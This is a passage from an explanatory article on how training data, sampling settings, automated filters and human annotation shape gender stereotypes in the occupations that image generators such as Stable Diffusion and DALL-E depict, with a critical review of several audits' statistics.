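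Girrbach and colleagues first used three vision-language models to label a sample of boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They then trained a smaller, faster classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and ran it on the whole collection. Two people checked 648 images and found no women labelled as men or men labelled as women, though the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

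About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their overall share would predict. The topics most typical of white men included management and motor racing, while those most typical of white women included pregnancy and beauty pageants.

The team then tested how well such associations predict a model's behaviour. They used two lists of social categories, including the one from the Google Images study by Guilbeault and colleagues. For each category, they found all the images whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women. They compared this with the percentage of women in 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word.

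The correlation was 0.80, and a straight line through the points accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories (an R² of 0.64). For CLIP, the measure was how much closer each word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, and R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the pictures used.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data linearly predict 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This figure is an R², so it doesn't mean that balanced data would remove 60–70% of the bias. A generator that exactly doubled every occupation's distance from parity would have an R² of 1, even though it amplified the bias. An R² of 0.64 also leaves large errors for individual occupations, because the standard deviation around the fitted line is still 60% of the original standard deviation between categories.

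The correlation also doesn't show how much of the bias the training images caused. CLIP's own training data probably contain many of the same associations, so part of the agreement between LAION and Stable Diffusion could come through CLIP. A comparison by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, which Girrbach and colleagues describe, gives better evidence of a causal effect. CLIP models trained on a LAION collection of two billion pairs had twice the gender skew of those trained on LAION-400M. The collections differed in size as well as content, but the result shows that changing the data can greatly change the bias.

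The relationship may also be nonlinear. Girrbach and colleagues think it is S-shaped for Stable Diffusion, with moderate majorities in the data becoming extreme ones in the output. If so, raising women from 10% to 20% of the engineers in a dataset might barely change the generated images, while the same increase near 50% could change them a lot. The evidence for this shape is weak. More flexible curves raised R² by only one to three points, and many categories with mostly women in the data still produced mostly men. The count also includes captions that state a gender, so it has the distortion that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

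### Sampling settings that change the mix

Even with the data and the trained network fixed, the gender mix depends on the settings used to generate an image. The most important is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. At each noise-removal step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The generator combines them as

prediction = without + w × (with − without)

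where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, this is simply the prediction with the prompt. Higher values produce images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

Guidance favours images that are more typical of the prompt, and if most of the engineers in the training data are men, a picture of a man is more typical of "engineer". Suppose, as an idealised case, that gender is the only clue to occupation, and that women are half of the people the generator shows without a prompt but a quarter of those it shows for "engineer" at w = 1. The odds of a woman are then 1 to 3 at w = 1, and guidance raises them to the power w. At w = 2 they are 1 to 9, or 10% women, and at w = 4 they are 1 to 81, or about 1%. Real pictures contain many other clues, such as tools and clothing, so the effect is smaller in practice.

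Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how the guidance scale affects the gender mix of images from several generators. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, they varied the scale from 1 to 5 for 33 occupations. The gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women averaged 15.9 percentage points.

The effect was also more consistent for male-majority jobs. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance across combinations of occupation and prompt wording. In FLUX.2, higher guidance pushed the output further towards the workforce majority in 96% of the combinations for male-majority jobs, but in only 40% for female-majority jobs. Their explanation is that the model's prediction without a prompt is skewed towards women, and guidance pushes the output away from that prediction. The share of women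 tended to fall with higher guidance in occupations where it was below about 63% at low guidance. When the researchers shifted the no-prompt prediction towards men, this threshold moved to 50%, which supports their explanation.

Guidance complicates attempts to reach parity by curating data. If FLUX.2 showed an occupation as half women at low guidance, it would tend to show more men at the higher settings people normally use. Kim and colleagues found a similar drift in versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias. In one version, the share of women varied by an average of 19.3 points across guidance scales.

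The number of noise-removal steps can also affect the gender mix of generated images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on datasets with a known bias, such as digits that usually appear on a particular background colour. Depending on the generation settings, the same trained network could produce less bias than its data or more. They also generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising after a score for image quality had levelled off. The share of women therefore fell by about three quarters, though by less than four percentage points. This test covered only one occupation and one prompt.

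Given these results, guidance could have caused some of the 4.35 points of amplification that caption differences didn't explain. Seshadri and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 steps throughout, so their study can't show how much guidance contributed.

### Why commercial products reveal little about their data

Commercial image services also make adjustments between the training data and the generated image. In 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The company applied it "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In its internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was in place. This figure is based on users' impressions and doesn't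 measure the share of women shown in any occupation.

The announcement doesn't explain how the technique worked, but a simple version might add "female" to half of a service's prompts for engineers and "male" to the other half. If the generator followed stated genders as reliably as Stable Diffusion does, about 50% of the engineers it showed would be women, whether women were 5% or 50% of the engineers in its training images. Auditors could therefore learn almost nothing about the gender mix of the training images from the output.

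OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* distinguishes improvements to the model from measures in the surrounding system, such as refusals by ChatGPT and software that screens prompts. In an early trial, OpenAI found that the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, young and female. It responded by tuning ChatGPT to rewrite prompts with more diverse descriptions.

An audit therefore can't show that training data caused the 82% share of women that Hammad and Sowah found in DALL-E 3's images. The same applies to Gupta and Brown's preliminary comparison, which found less gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-image-1 than in Stable Diffusion for four of five occupations.

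### How much of a stereotype curation could remove

No single study measures how much of the gender imbalance in generated images comes from the training images, but results from Seshadri and colleagues allow a rough estimate for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the "face of" prompt, generated images for the 48 occupations that kept the same majority gender were on average 32.8 points from parity. After both caption corrections, 1.1 points of amplification remained unexplained. For the portrait prompt, the figures were 41.0 and 8.7 points. Training images with suitable captions therefore account for roughly 80–97% of the average distance from parity.

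That range is best read as an upper limit. It assumes that changing the gender mix of the training images would change the mix of the generated images correspondingly, but the study didn't retrain a model to test this. The range also leaves out occupations whose majority gender flipped, and it comes from an old generator at one guidance setting. Retraining a generator on a balanced dataset is a more direct test.

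A curator who only balanced the number of women and men would probably achieve less. In the mechanic example, if the curator added pictures of women until they matched the number of men, and the new captions stated gender as often as the old ones, women would be 50% of all the mechanics but only about 31% of those in pictures whose captions left gender out. If the generator exactly matched the gender mix in those pictures, its output would move from 9% women to 31%, closing a little over half of the gap to parity. Rewriting the new captions to say just "mechanic" would close more of it. Seshadri and colleagues similarly suggest that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts may reduce amplification.

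In Stable Diffusion, balancing the number of men and women in the training images could plausibly remove about half of the stereotype on its own, and perhaps four fifths if the captions are also right. The first figure is especially uncertain because it rests on one occupation. In newer models such as FLUX.2, strong guidance could undo part of either gain.

The balancing would also have to happen within each occupation. Raising women from 35% to 42% of all the people in LAION-400M would do little to increase the share of women among generated engineers if the extra pictures showed nurses. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, similarly found that models underrepresented racial minorities more in some contexts than in others. It argues that scarcity in the data can't be the only problem, because models would then underrepresent a minority in every context.

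## What automated filters do to images of women and men

Filters meant to remove bad captions or pornography can unintentionally change the gender mix of a dataset before anyone tries to balance it. The mix shifts whenever a filter removes a larger fraction of the pictures of one gender than of the other.

Three numbers determine the size of the shift. Let p be the share of women in the pictures before filtering, a the pass rate for pictures of women (the percentage that survive the filter) and b the pass rate for pictures of men. Then

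women's share afterwards = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a filter keeps 50% of the pictures of women and 60% of the pictures of men, a set with 40 pictures of women and 60 of men shrinks to 20 of women and 36 of men. The share showing women falls from 40% to about 36%.

Filtering multiplies the odds, or the number of women per man, by a/b, the share of images of women that it keeps divided by the share of images of men. The total amount of data removed doesn't matter. A filter can discard 90% of a dataset without changing the gender mix if it removes images of women and men at the same rate. Discarding only 5% can shift the mix noticeably if nearly all the removed images show women. When developers apply several filters in a row, the ratios multiply.

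Predicting a filter's effect on an occupational stereotype requires a and b for pictures of each occupation. The available audits measured them only for people in general, so for engineers or nurses they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### CLIP filtering in DataComp

Many public datasets are built with a filter that keeps image–text pairs with a high CLIP score. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this filter on CommonPool, a web scrape of 12.8 billion pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods. They used a smaller version of 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp's creators had done. LAION built its datasets in a similar way, with slightly different thresholds.

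The team ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. These images included 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

The filter raised the number of men per woman from 1.421 to 1.639, but this is a smaller change than it sounds. Women's share of the people fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. The filter kept about 25% of the women and 29% of the men. If the same ratio held for engineers, women's share of the engineers in a collection would fall from 20% to about 18%.

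Hong and colleagues also labelled faces by comparing them with reference photographs of people who had stated their own gender. Under these labels, 608 of 2,444 women and 847 of 3,070 men passed, which lowers women's share from 44.3% to 41.8%. The images came from the same sample and the comparison also used CLIP, so this isn't an independent replication. With samples of this size, the true gap in pass rates could plausibly be anywhere from about half a percentage point to five points.

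The gap also varied with age and race. Girls outnumbered boys in the youngest age groups and passed more often, but above about age 20, men outnumbered women and passed more often. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. Pictures of workers mostly show adults, so the overall figures may understate the gap in those pictures.

Filtering images by how well they match their captions could disadvantage women in pictures of work. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that found CLIP assigned labels such as "executive" and "doctor" to pictures of men more often than to pictures of women. A photograph of a woman captioned "executive" might therefore score 0.23 and a very similar one of a man 0.25. With the team's threshold of 0.243, the filter would keep the man's photograph and discard the woman's, even though her caption was just as accurate.

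The words in captions offer some support for this. Among captions that mentioned a woman or a man, the researchers looked for other common words whose pass rate differed between the two groups. Captions with "career", "technology" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned a man. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned a woman. This is the closest the audit comes to occupations, but the evidence is weak. The researchers picked the words with the widest gaps from a long list, and included words that appeared in as few as 100 captions, so some of the gaps are probably due to chance.

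Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, about twice the rate for all captions. The gap is smaller against English captions alone, which passed 48% of the time. Many of the captions that mention women probably come from shopping pages, where "women's shoes" describes the picture exactly. Mentions of women can therefore become more common after filtering while the share of women's faces falls.

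A gap in pass rates also doesn't prove that CLIP filters out images because they show women. Hong and colleagues point out that pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful captions. Stock photography sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next type, and pictures from the New York Times passed much more often than average. The Rutgers team counted both sources as human-curated. In its study, women made up a larger share of programmers and engineers in stock photographs than in the workforce, so a CLIP filter that keeps more of these photographs could offset some of its loss of images of women from other sources. The audit didn't count women separately for each website, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

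A stricter threshold would probably widen the gap, because a small difference in average scores has a larger relative effect when fewer pictures pass. If the scores for pictures of women and men follow bell curves with the same spread, the pass rates of 25% and 29% imply that the average picture of a woman scores only about 0.12 standard deviations lower than the average picture of a man. Under the same assumption, if a developer raised the threshold until 1% of the pictures of men passed, about 0.73% of the pictures of women would pass, and women's share would drop from 41% to 34%.

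### Filtering for benchmark performance

Developers choose CLIP thresholds largely by training a new CLIP model on the filtered data and testing how well it classifies images. A filter that does well on these tests may also strengthen social associations. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, looked for this pattern in 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets.

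They used association tests, which measure how close two groups are to pleasant and unpleasant things in a model's lists of numbers. For each picture or word that represents a woman, the researchers calculated its average similarity to a set of pleasant items and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. They did the same for men. The effect size is

d = (average for women − average for men) / standard deviation over both groups

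A positive d means that the model associates women more with pleasant things. The researchers treated this as the expected stereotype because earlier studies had found it in text. Other tests compared racial groups, young people with old people, flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons.

The choice of training data predicted the effect sizes better than any other factor. Model architecture, model size and the number of training pairs had no significant effect. The team compared the other models with those trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word. Effect sizes were 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, a dataset that a neural network had filtered for performance. They were 0.40 higher for CommonPool and 0.36 higher for DataComp, whose makers had relied more on simple rules.

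Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters built to improve performance tend to go with more bias, and that filtering by neural network increases it further. The comparison supports this only loosely, because the datasets differ in their sources and captions as well as their filters. Replacing names could by itself explain part of the low scores for CC12M. The coefficients also combine all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons. A model that associates flowers more strongly with pleasant things gets a higher "bias" score, but this is hardly a social harm and may reflect a better model.

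The gender results went the other way. In two of the four combinations of pictures and words, better-performing models associated men more, and women less, with pleasant things (correlations of −0.51 and −0.27). That could be a problem of its own, but it isn't an occupational stereotype, because a model can associate women more than men with "pleasant" and still match "engineer" only with pictures of men.

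Biases of this kind affect which images a model selects. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) had three CLIP-type models retrieve images for a text and texts for an image. The models' internal associations closely predicted which items they retrieved, with an average correlation of 0.83. A CLIP filter uses the same similarity scores as retrieval, so it probably inherits the same associations. This study, too, measured pleasantness rather than occupation.

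### DALL-E 2 and the missing women CEOs

Neither CLIP audit involved training an image generator. The clearest case of a filter changing the people a model draws still comes from OpenAI's account of preparing the data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 generator. OpenAI built classifiers to find sexual and violent images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures so that it could remove them.

OpenAI first wrote a description of each category and collected a few hundred images that did and didn't belong to it. It then improved the classifiers with two rounds of human labelling. In one, people labelled images that a deliberately oversensitive classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, so that the next version would wrongly flag fewer images. In the other, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data to find bad images that they tended to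 miss, then searched the collection for similar images and had people label those.

When OpenAI ran the finished classifiers on the whole dataset, it set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad pictures, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that developers can train a model on new things later but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

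People labelled some of the images by judging whether they were sexual or violent, and software extended those judgements to the rest, but nobody decided how many images of women to keep.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings. One learned from the original data and the other from the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

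OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. It suggested two possible causes for the difference. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women.

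### Harmless pictures that classifiers flag

There is good evidence that some classifiers are biased in this way. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three programs that detect sexual or otherwise offensive images ("not safe for work", or NSFW). They ran the programs on two collections of everyday photographs, GCC and MSCOCO, in which people had already labelled the perceived gender of everyone shown. They treated every photograph as safe, so any flag counted as an error.

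The largest gap came from a classifier that LAION released with its five-billion-pair dataset. On GCC, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. Most of the women it flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Many of the flagged men looked feminine or didn't conform to gender norms.

Leu and colleagues then covered random parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed, to find which area affected it most. In nearly every case, it was a face. In one picture, it was a woman's face, even though a man beside her was showing far more skin. The classifier seems to have learned that a feminine face is itself a sign of sexual content. Age may also contribute, since the classifier flagged 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29 but only 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64.

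The table applies the filtering formula to these results and those from the DataComp and DALL-E 2 filters. The DALL-E 2 calculation uses the change in caption words instead of pass rates and starts from an assumed equal number of women and men.

| Filter | Women kept | Men kept | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, Rekognition labels (Hong and colleagues) | 25% | 29% | 41.3% | 37.9% |
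| LAION's NSFW classifier on GCC (Leu and colleagues) | 81.5% | 99.3% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| LAION's NSFW classifier on MSCOCO (Leu and colleagues) | 94.9% | 99.2% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| NSFW concepts matched by CLIP, on GCC (Leu and colleagues) | 94.5% | 95.9% | 36.3% | 36.0% |
| DALL-E 2 filters, caption words (OpenAI) | 86% | 94% | 50% | 47.8% |

The effect depends on the filter and on the pictures. The program that compares an image with a list of NSFW concepts hardly changed the gender mix, and LAION used a similar method to filter LAION-400M. LAION released the more skewed classifier for others to use but did not filter its own five-billion-pair dataset with it.

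Newer filters differ in whether they are stricter with images of women or men. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested vision-language models that give a written reason for each moderation decision, using the same human-labelled part of GCC. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. A developer therefore can't assume that an automated filter will reduce the share of women, or that a more capable one will be neutral.

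### Can so small a shift explain the CEO result?

The average shift in DALL-E 2's data is far too small to explain, on its own, the drop in women among generated CEOs. OpenAI didn't publish counts for the CEO prompt, so suppose women were 25% of the CEOs from the unfiltered model and 2% from the filtered one. Pass rates of 86% for images of women and 94% for images of men would lower 25% only to 23%. Even the large gap that Leu and colleagues found on GCC would lower it only to 21%. To reach 2% through the data alone, the filters would have had to discard about 94% of the pictures of women CEOs while discarding 5% of the whole dataset.

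The filters may well have removed women in some occupations more than in others. If the scraped pictures of "businesswomen" included sexualised models, like those Kay and colleagues found among construction workers, a sexual-content filter would remove a larger share of them than of pictures of women in general. Counting the words "woman" and "man" in captions can't detect this. It also misses every picture whose caption gives a woman's name or says only "CEO", and captions of the second kind, which don't mention gender, are the most like the prompt.

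Guidance could then have magnified the difference. In the idealised case from the discussion of guidance, where gender is the only clue to occupation, the odds of a woman in the output are

(odds with the prompt)^w × (odds without a prompt)^(1 − w)

where w is the guidance scale. If a filter multiplies both odds by the same factor r, the output changes by r^w × r^(1 − w), which is just r. So guidance does nothing to a loss of women that is equal across all kinds of picture. But suppose the filter cuts the odds by 30% for CEOs and by 8.5% for people in general, the second figure being roughly what the word counts imply. With w = 4, the odds in the output fall by 69%, and a generator that used to show 25% women CEOs would show about 9%.

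This is only an illustration, since OpenAI reported neither the guidance scale nor the pass rate for CEOs. But it shows how a modest loss in one occupation could have a large effect on the images.

Chance may also have contributed, because OpenAI trained one model on each version of the data, and two training runs can differ somewhat even on identical data. The company called its first observations anecdotal. The word counts confirm that the filters removed more mentions of women, but they don't measure how much the images of CEOs changed. The case is good evidence that a safety filter can worsen an occupational stereotype, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

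### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI kept the filters and corrected for the imbalance by reweighting, which makes some training images count more than others. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, cats make up two thirds of the remaining images. Counting each remaining dog twice during training gives cats and dogs equal weight again.

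With real data, nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI mixed equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of an image is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This ratio estimates how much more common that kind of image was before filtering, so multiplying by it restores the original frequency.

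OpenAI wanted the classifier to recognise broad categories that had lost many images. A powerful classifier might instead have learned the exact rule that the filters used, so OpenAI put a simple one on top of a small CLIP model.

After reweighting, the changes in frequency for "woman" and "man" shrank from 14% and 6% to about 1% each. One was a decrease and the other an increase, but OpenAI's account lists the two words in inconsistent order, so it is unclear which word decreased. The company also trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a problem, the results became much more like those of the unfiltered model, though it gave no percentages.

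This correction was entirely automated, and it seems to have undone most of the damage the filter had caused. But OpenAI aimed only to match the unfiltered data, which already produced more men than women as CEOs, and said it was leaving the original bias for later work. When it previewed DALL-E 2 to a limited group from April 2022, early users still flagged biased images, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

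The method has limits even for that modest goal. Weights can't bring back a kind of image that the filter has removed completely. If only a handful survive, a high weight makes the model train repeatedly on the same few pictures. A deliberately weak classifier may also correct the overall balance between women and men but miss a larger loss of images of women CEOs. OpenAI's published word counts wouldn't show that loss. Planned balancing, in which a developer chooses a target for each occupation, doesn't depend on what the unfiltered data contained.

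### Looser filters for DALL-E 3

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for particular categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful images. It said it made these changes to enlarge the training set and reduce the model's bias against generating women.

Loosening a filter can help women in particular, as figures from Leu and colleagues show. Their most skewed classifier already passed 99.3% of the pictures of men in GCC, so a looser version could add almost no men. Halving its error rate for both genders would raise the share of women after filtering from 31.9% to 34.2%. With no errors, the share would be 36.3%.

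OpenAI published no comparison between DALL-E 3's new filters and the old ones, and no figures for occupations, so it is impossible to tell how much the new filters helped. Early versions of DALL-E 3 tended to show women by default, but OpenAI describes this tendency as similar to DALL-E 2's, so it isn't clear evidence that the new filters worked. ChatGPT also rewrites prompts, which further obscures any effect of the filters.

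Filters can also remove images after generation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a safety checker that replaces flagged pictures with black ones, and DALL-E 3 uses a classifier to detect sexual content in its output. If a checker wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men, users will see a smaller share of women than the model produces. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL-E 3 occasionally responded to harmless prompts with suggestive images, especially of women, so even an accurate checker would remove images of women more often.

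### A filter for beauty, trained on human ratings

Some developers then select for attractive images. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses CLIP's list of numbers for a picture to estimate the score from 1 to 10 that people would give the picture. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this collection. Only about 625,000 of the images score 6.5 or more, and researchers often use that subset to tune generators.

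Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions of images that scored above and below 6.5. They measured how much more often each term appeared in captions of the higher-scoring images than chance would predict. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the strongest association with a high score. Images whose captions mentioned men were more likely to score below 6.5.

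So this filter works in the opposite direction from the CLIP and DALL-E 2 filters, at least by the measure of caption words. It also has the most direct connection to human taste. The predictor learned from three sets of ratings:

| Images | Number | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in online photography contests | 255,530 | Members of an English-language website, about 210 ratings per image |
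| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts, usually one rating per image |
| Pictures with logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts, usually one rating per image |

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, combined them and settled on the design partly by looking at the results and following his own taste.

Taylor and colleagues relate the preference for women to the male gaze, the idea that much of Western art presents women for a male viewer's pleasure. The audit doesn't establish this. Nobody surveyed the people who rated the AI-generated pictures, so the proportion of men among them is unknown. The predictor also gave nude paintings lower scores than portraits in a large collection of art, which is hard to explain by sexual appeal alone. A simpler explanation is that the predictor gives high scores to realistic portraits, whose captions often contain the word "woman". Captions may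 also be more likely to mention a woman's gender than a man's, as the training captions for mechanics were.

A filter can raise the share of women in a dataset without raising their share among the people shown at work. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures of one person each, half are portraits and half show people at their jobs. Women are 80% of the people in the portraits and 20% of the workers. A filter for beauty keeps 20% of the portraits and 5% of the work pictures, and within each kind it keeps women and men at the same rate. Women's share of the whole set rises from 50% to 68%, but they are still 20% of the workers.

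| | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 400 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| At work | 100 | 400 | 5 | 20 |
| All pictures | 500 | 500 | 85 | 40 |

Women's share of all the people pictured rises from 50% to 68%, but their share of the workers stays at 20%. Training a generator on the filtered data would therefore give it no new tendency to draw a woman for "engineer". The ratio of work pictures to portraits also falls to a quarter of what it was in the original data.

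Portraits of women make up a smaller share of the real subset than of this example. "Woman" and "women" appear in 15,706 of its captions, or about 2.5%, and many of the highest-rated pictures that Taylor and colleagues inspected were landscapes and city views. They didn't test occupations, but they warn against treating including women as a benefit in itself, because a model trained on more attractive pictures of women may become better at producing sexual images of them.

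## What people add when they select and annotate training images

The beauty filter was trained on people's ratings of pictures, but people also choose training images, describe them, and label the people in them. Someone choosing images may pass over a photograph of a woman engineer on a building site for a more familiar picture of an engineer. Someone describing the photograph may write "woman in a hard hat", which keeps it in the data but teaches a generator nothing about engineers. Someone labelling gender may mark her as a man because a helmet hides her face. A wrong gender label has little direct effect on a generator, which learns from pictures and captions, but it causes errors when developers use the labels to measure or balance the data.

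### Women and men in hand-annotated collections

Before web scrapes became common, researchers mostly trained image software on collections of a few hundred thousand pictures that people had annotated by hand. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured the gender skew of two of these collections. One of them, imSitu, contains pictures of activities, annotated with who is doing what. Men outnumbered women in the pictures for 64.6% of its 212 human-activity verbs, and women averaged about 29% of the people shown for those verbs. Driving, shooting and coaching leaned heavily towards men, while shopping, washing and microwaving leaned towards women.

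The second, COCO, is the MSCOCO collection used in the tests of NSFW classifiers. People wrote five captions for each photograph. Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the captions and found that 37% of the object types they studied appeared with one gender more than twice as often as with the other. The pictures came mostly from the web, and careful annotation describes them more accurately without changing who is in them.

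*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) compares COCO with Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of 3.3 million captioned images that software collected from the web. Paid online workers labelled 35,347 people in a sample of GCC, marking 63.6% as men and 35.1% as women. Annotators for an earlier study of COCO had marked 47.4% as men and 23.7% as women. Garcia and colleagues conclude that COCO, which was annotated by hand, is more balanced, because the gap between men and women is 23.7 percentage points in COCO and 28.5 in GCC.

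That conclusion depends on the people not labelled as a man or a woman, who make up 29% of the people in COCO and 1% in GCC. A large unlabelled group shrinks the gap between men's and women's shares of the total, even if the labelled people are no more balanced. Among people with a gender label, women are 33.3% in COCO and 35.6% in GCC, which reverses the ranking. The table adds two web collections from earlier sections.

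| Collection | Who labelled gender | Women among people labelled as women or men |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, annotated by hand | People | 33% |
| GCC, crawled | People | 36% |
| DataComp's CommonPool, crawled, images with one face | Software | 41% |
| LAION-400M, crawled and filtered | Software | 45% |

The methods differ too much to rank all four, but these figures provide no evidence that hand annotation brought COCO closer to parity than the crawls, or that human choice made it worse. COCO was built to help software recognise everyday objects, and the photographs people upload to the web would be enough to explain a shortage of women.

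The activities shown in the pictures matter more for an occupational stereotype than the overall count of women and men. In GCC, 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were playing sports. Combined with the overall numbers of women and men, these figures imply that women were about 53% of the people posing but about 10% of those playing sports. So GCC, the crawled collection, has strong activity skews of the same general kind as imSitu. The two collections' categories are too different to tell which is more stereotyped, and neither measures occupations directly, although coaching comes close.

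Software trained on human-labeled pictures still exaggerated their gender skew. Zhao and colleagues trained a recognition model on imSitu and had it label new pictures. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the model's labels. Across all the verbs, the majority gender's share grew by an average of 5 percentage points. The team then constrained the model's predictions to stay near the proportions in the training data. This cut the average exaggeration by 40.5%, but it could not correct the imbalance already in the hand-annotated pictures.

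People who choose images could reduce that imbalance by looking for women coaches or men doing the washing. Without such a goal, they may increase it, as people's choices in the experiment by Kay and colleagues suggest.

### What people write about a picture

An image generator learns to connect a picture with the words in its caption, so a describer can add a stereotype even to a balanced set of images. Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions written by crowdworkers. Van Miltenburg's *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016) showed that many of these crowdworkers described more than was visible. The makers of the dataset's smaller predecessor had believed that people who knew nothing about a photograph's context would describe only what they could see.

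One picture shows a bald man with crossed arms looking at a blonde woman. Two of the five describers wrote that her boss was scolding or criticising her. A third mentioned a manager and an employee without saying which was which. Nothing in the picture shows which of them is the boss, but a generator trained on such captions would learn to draw bosses as men. Describers also guessed occupations from surroundings; one called a man in a workshop a graphics designer.

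These examples show how a stereotype can enter the annotations, but van Miltenburg didn't count how often guessed jobs matched the expected gender, so they don't show how large the effect is.

Accurate descriptions can also strengthen a stereotype. People state a gender more often when it is unexpected, so the plain job title comes to stand for the expected one. Hendricks (2018) gives the example of "male nurse" in *Women also Snowboard*, and the LAION captions for mechanics follow the same pattern. Van Miltenburg found a similar default for race in Flickr30K's pictures of babies. Describers mentioned race for fewer than 1% of the white babies, but for 3 of 66 Asian babies and 4 of 36 black babies. The numbers are small, but both groups had their race mentioned more often than white babies did.

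Curators could counter both problems by asking describers to give a job title only when there is independent evidence of the job, and to state everyone's gender or nobody's. Software can sometimes help. The software used to build GCC replaced names in captions with general terms, turning "Harrison Ford" into "actor". A similar step could use a record of a named woman's profession to connect her with "engineer", without anyone judging whether she looks like one. This would only work for people whose names appear in both the caption and the record.

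### Changing the task or the annotators

*Social Cues, Social Biases* (Otterbacher, 2018) reports an experiment that varied the task but kept the pictures the same. The 12 stock photographs showed bartenders, firefighters and police officers, all smiling and in uniform. Each job was represented by a black woman, a black man, a white woman and a white man. American crowdworkers described the pictures in their own words for $1 each. The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers, split almost equally between men and women.

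In half of the tasks, Otterbacher also showed the same three invented "popular tags" (smile, strong and clever) with every picture. The study tested whether people would describe workers who matched expectations in more general terms, such as "professional", and those who didn't through concrete details, such as what they were holding. Psychologists have found that readers take general descriptions as signs of lasting traits and concrete ones as signs of passing events.

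Without the tags, people didn't describe men in more general terms than women. With them, descriptions of male bartenders and firefighters contained more subjective words than descriptions of female ones. The odds that a description mentioned character or mood were also about 30% lower for women in these two jobs. For police officers, neither measure differed by gender. This small change to the screen was therefore enough for a gender difference to appear, since similar annotators described the same pictures with and without the tags.

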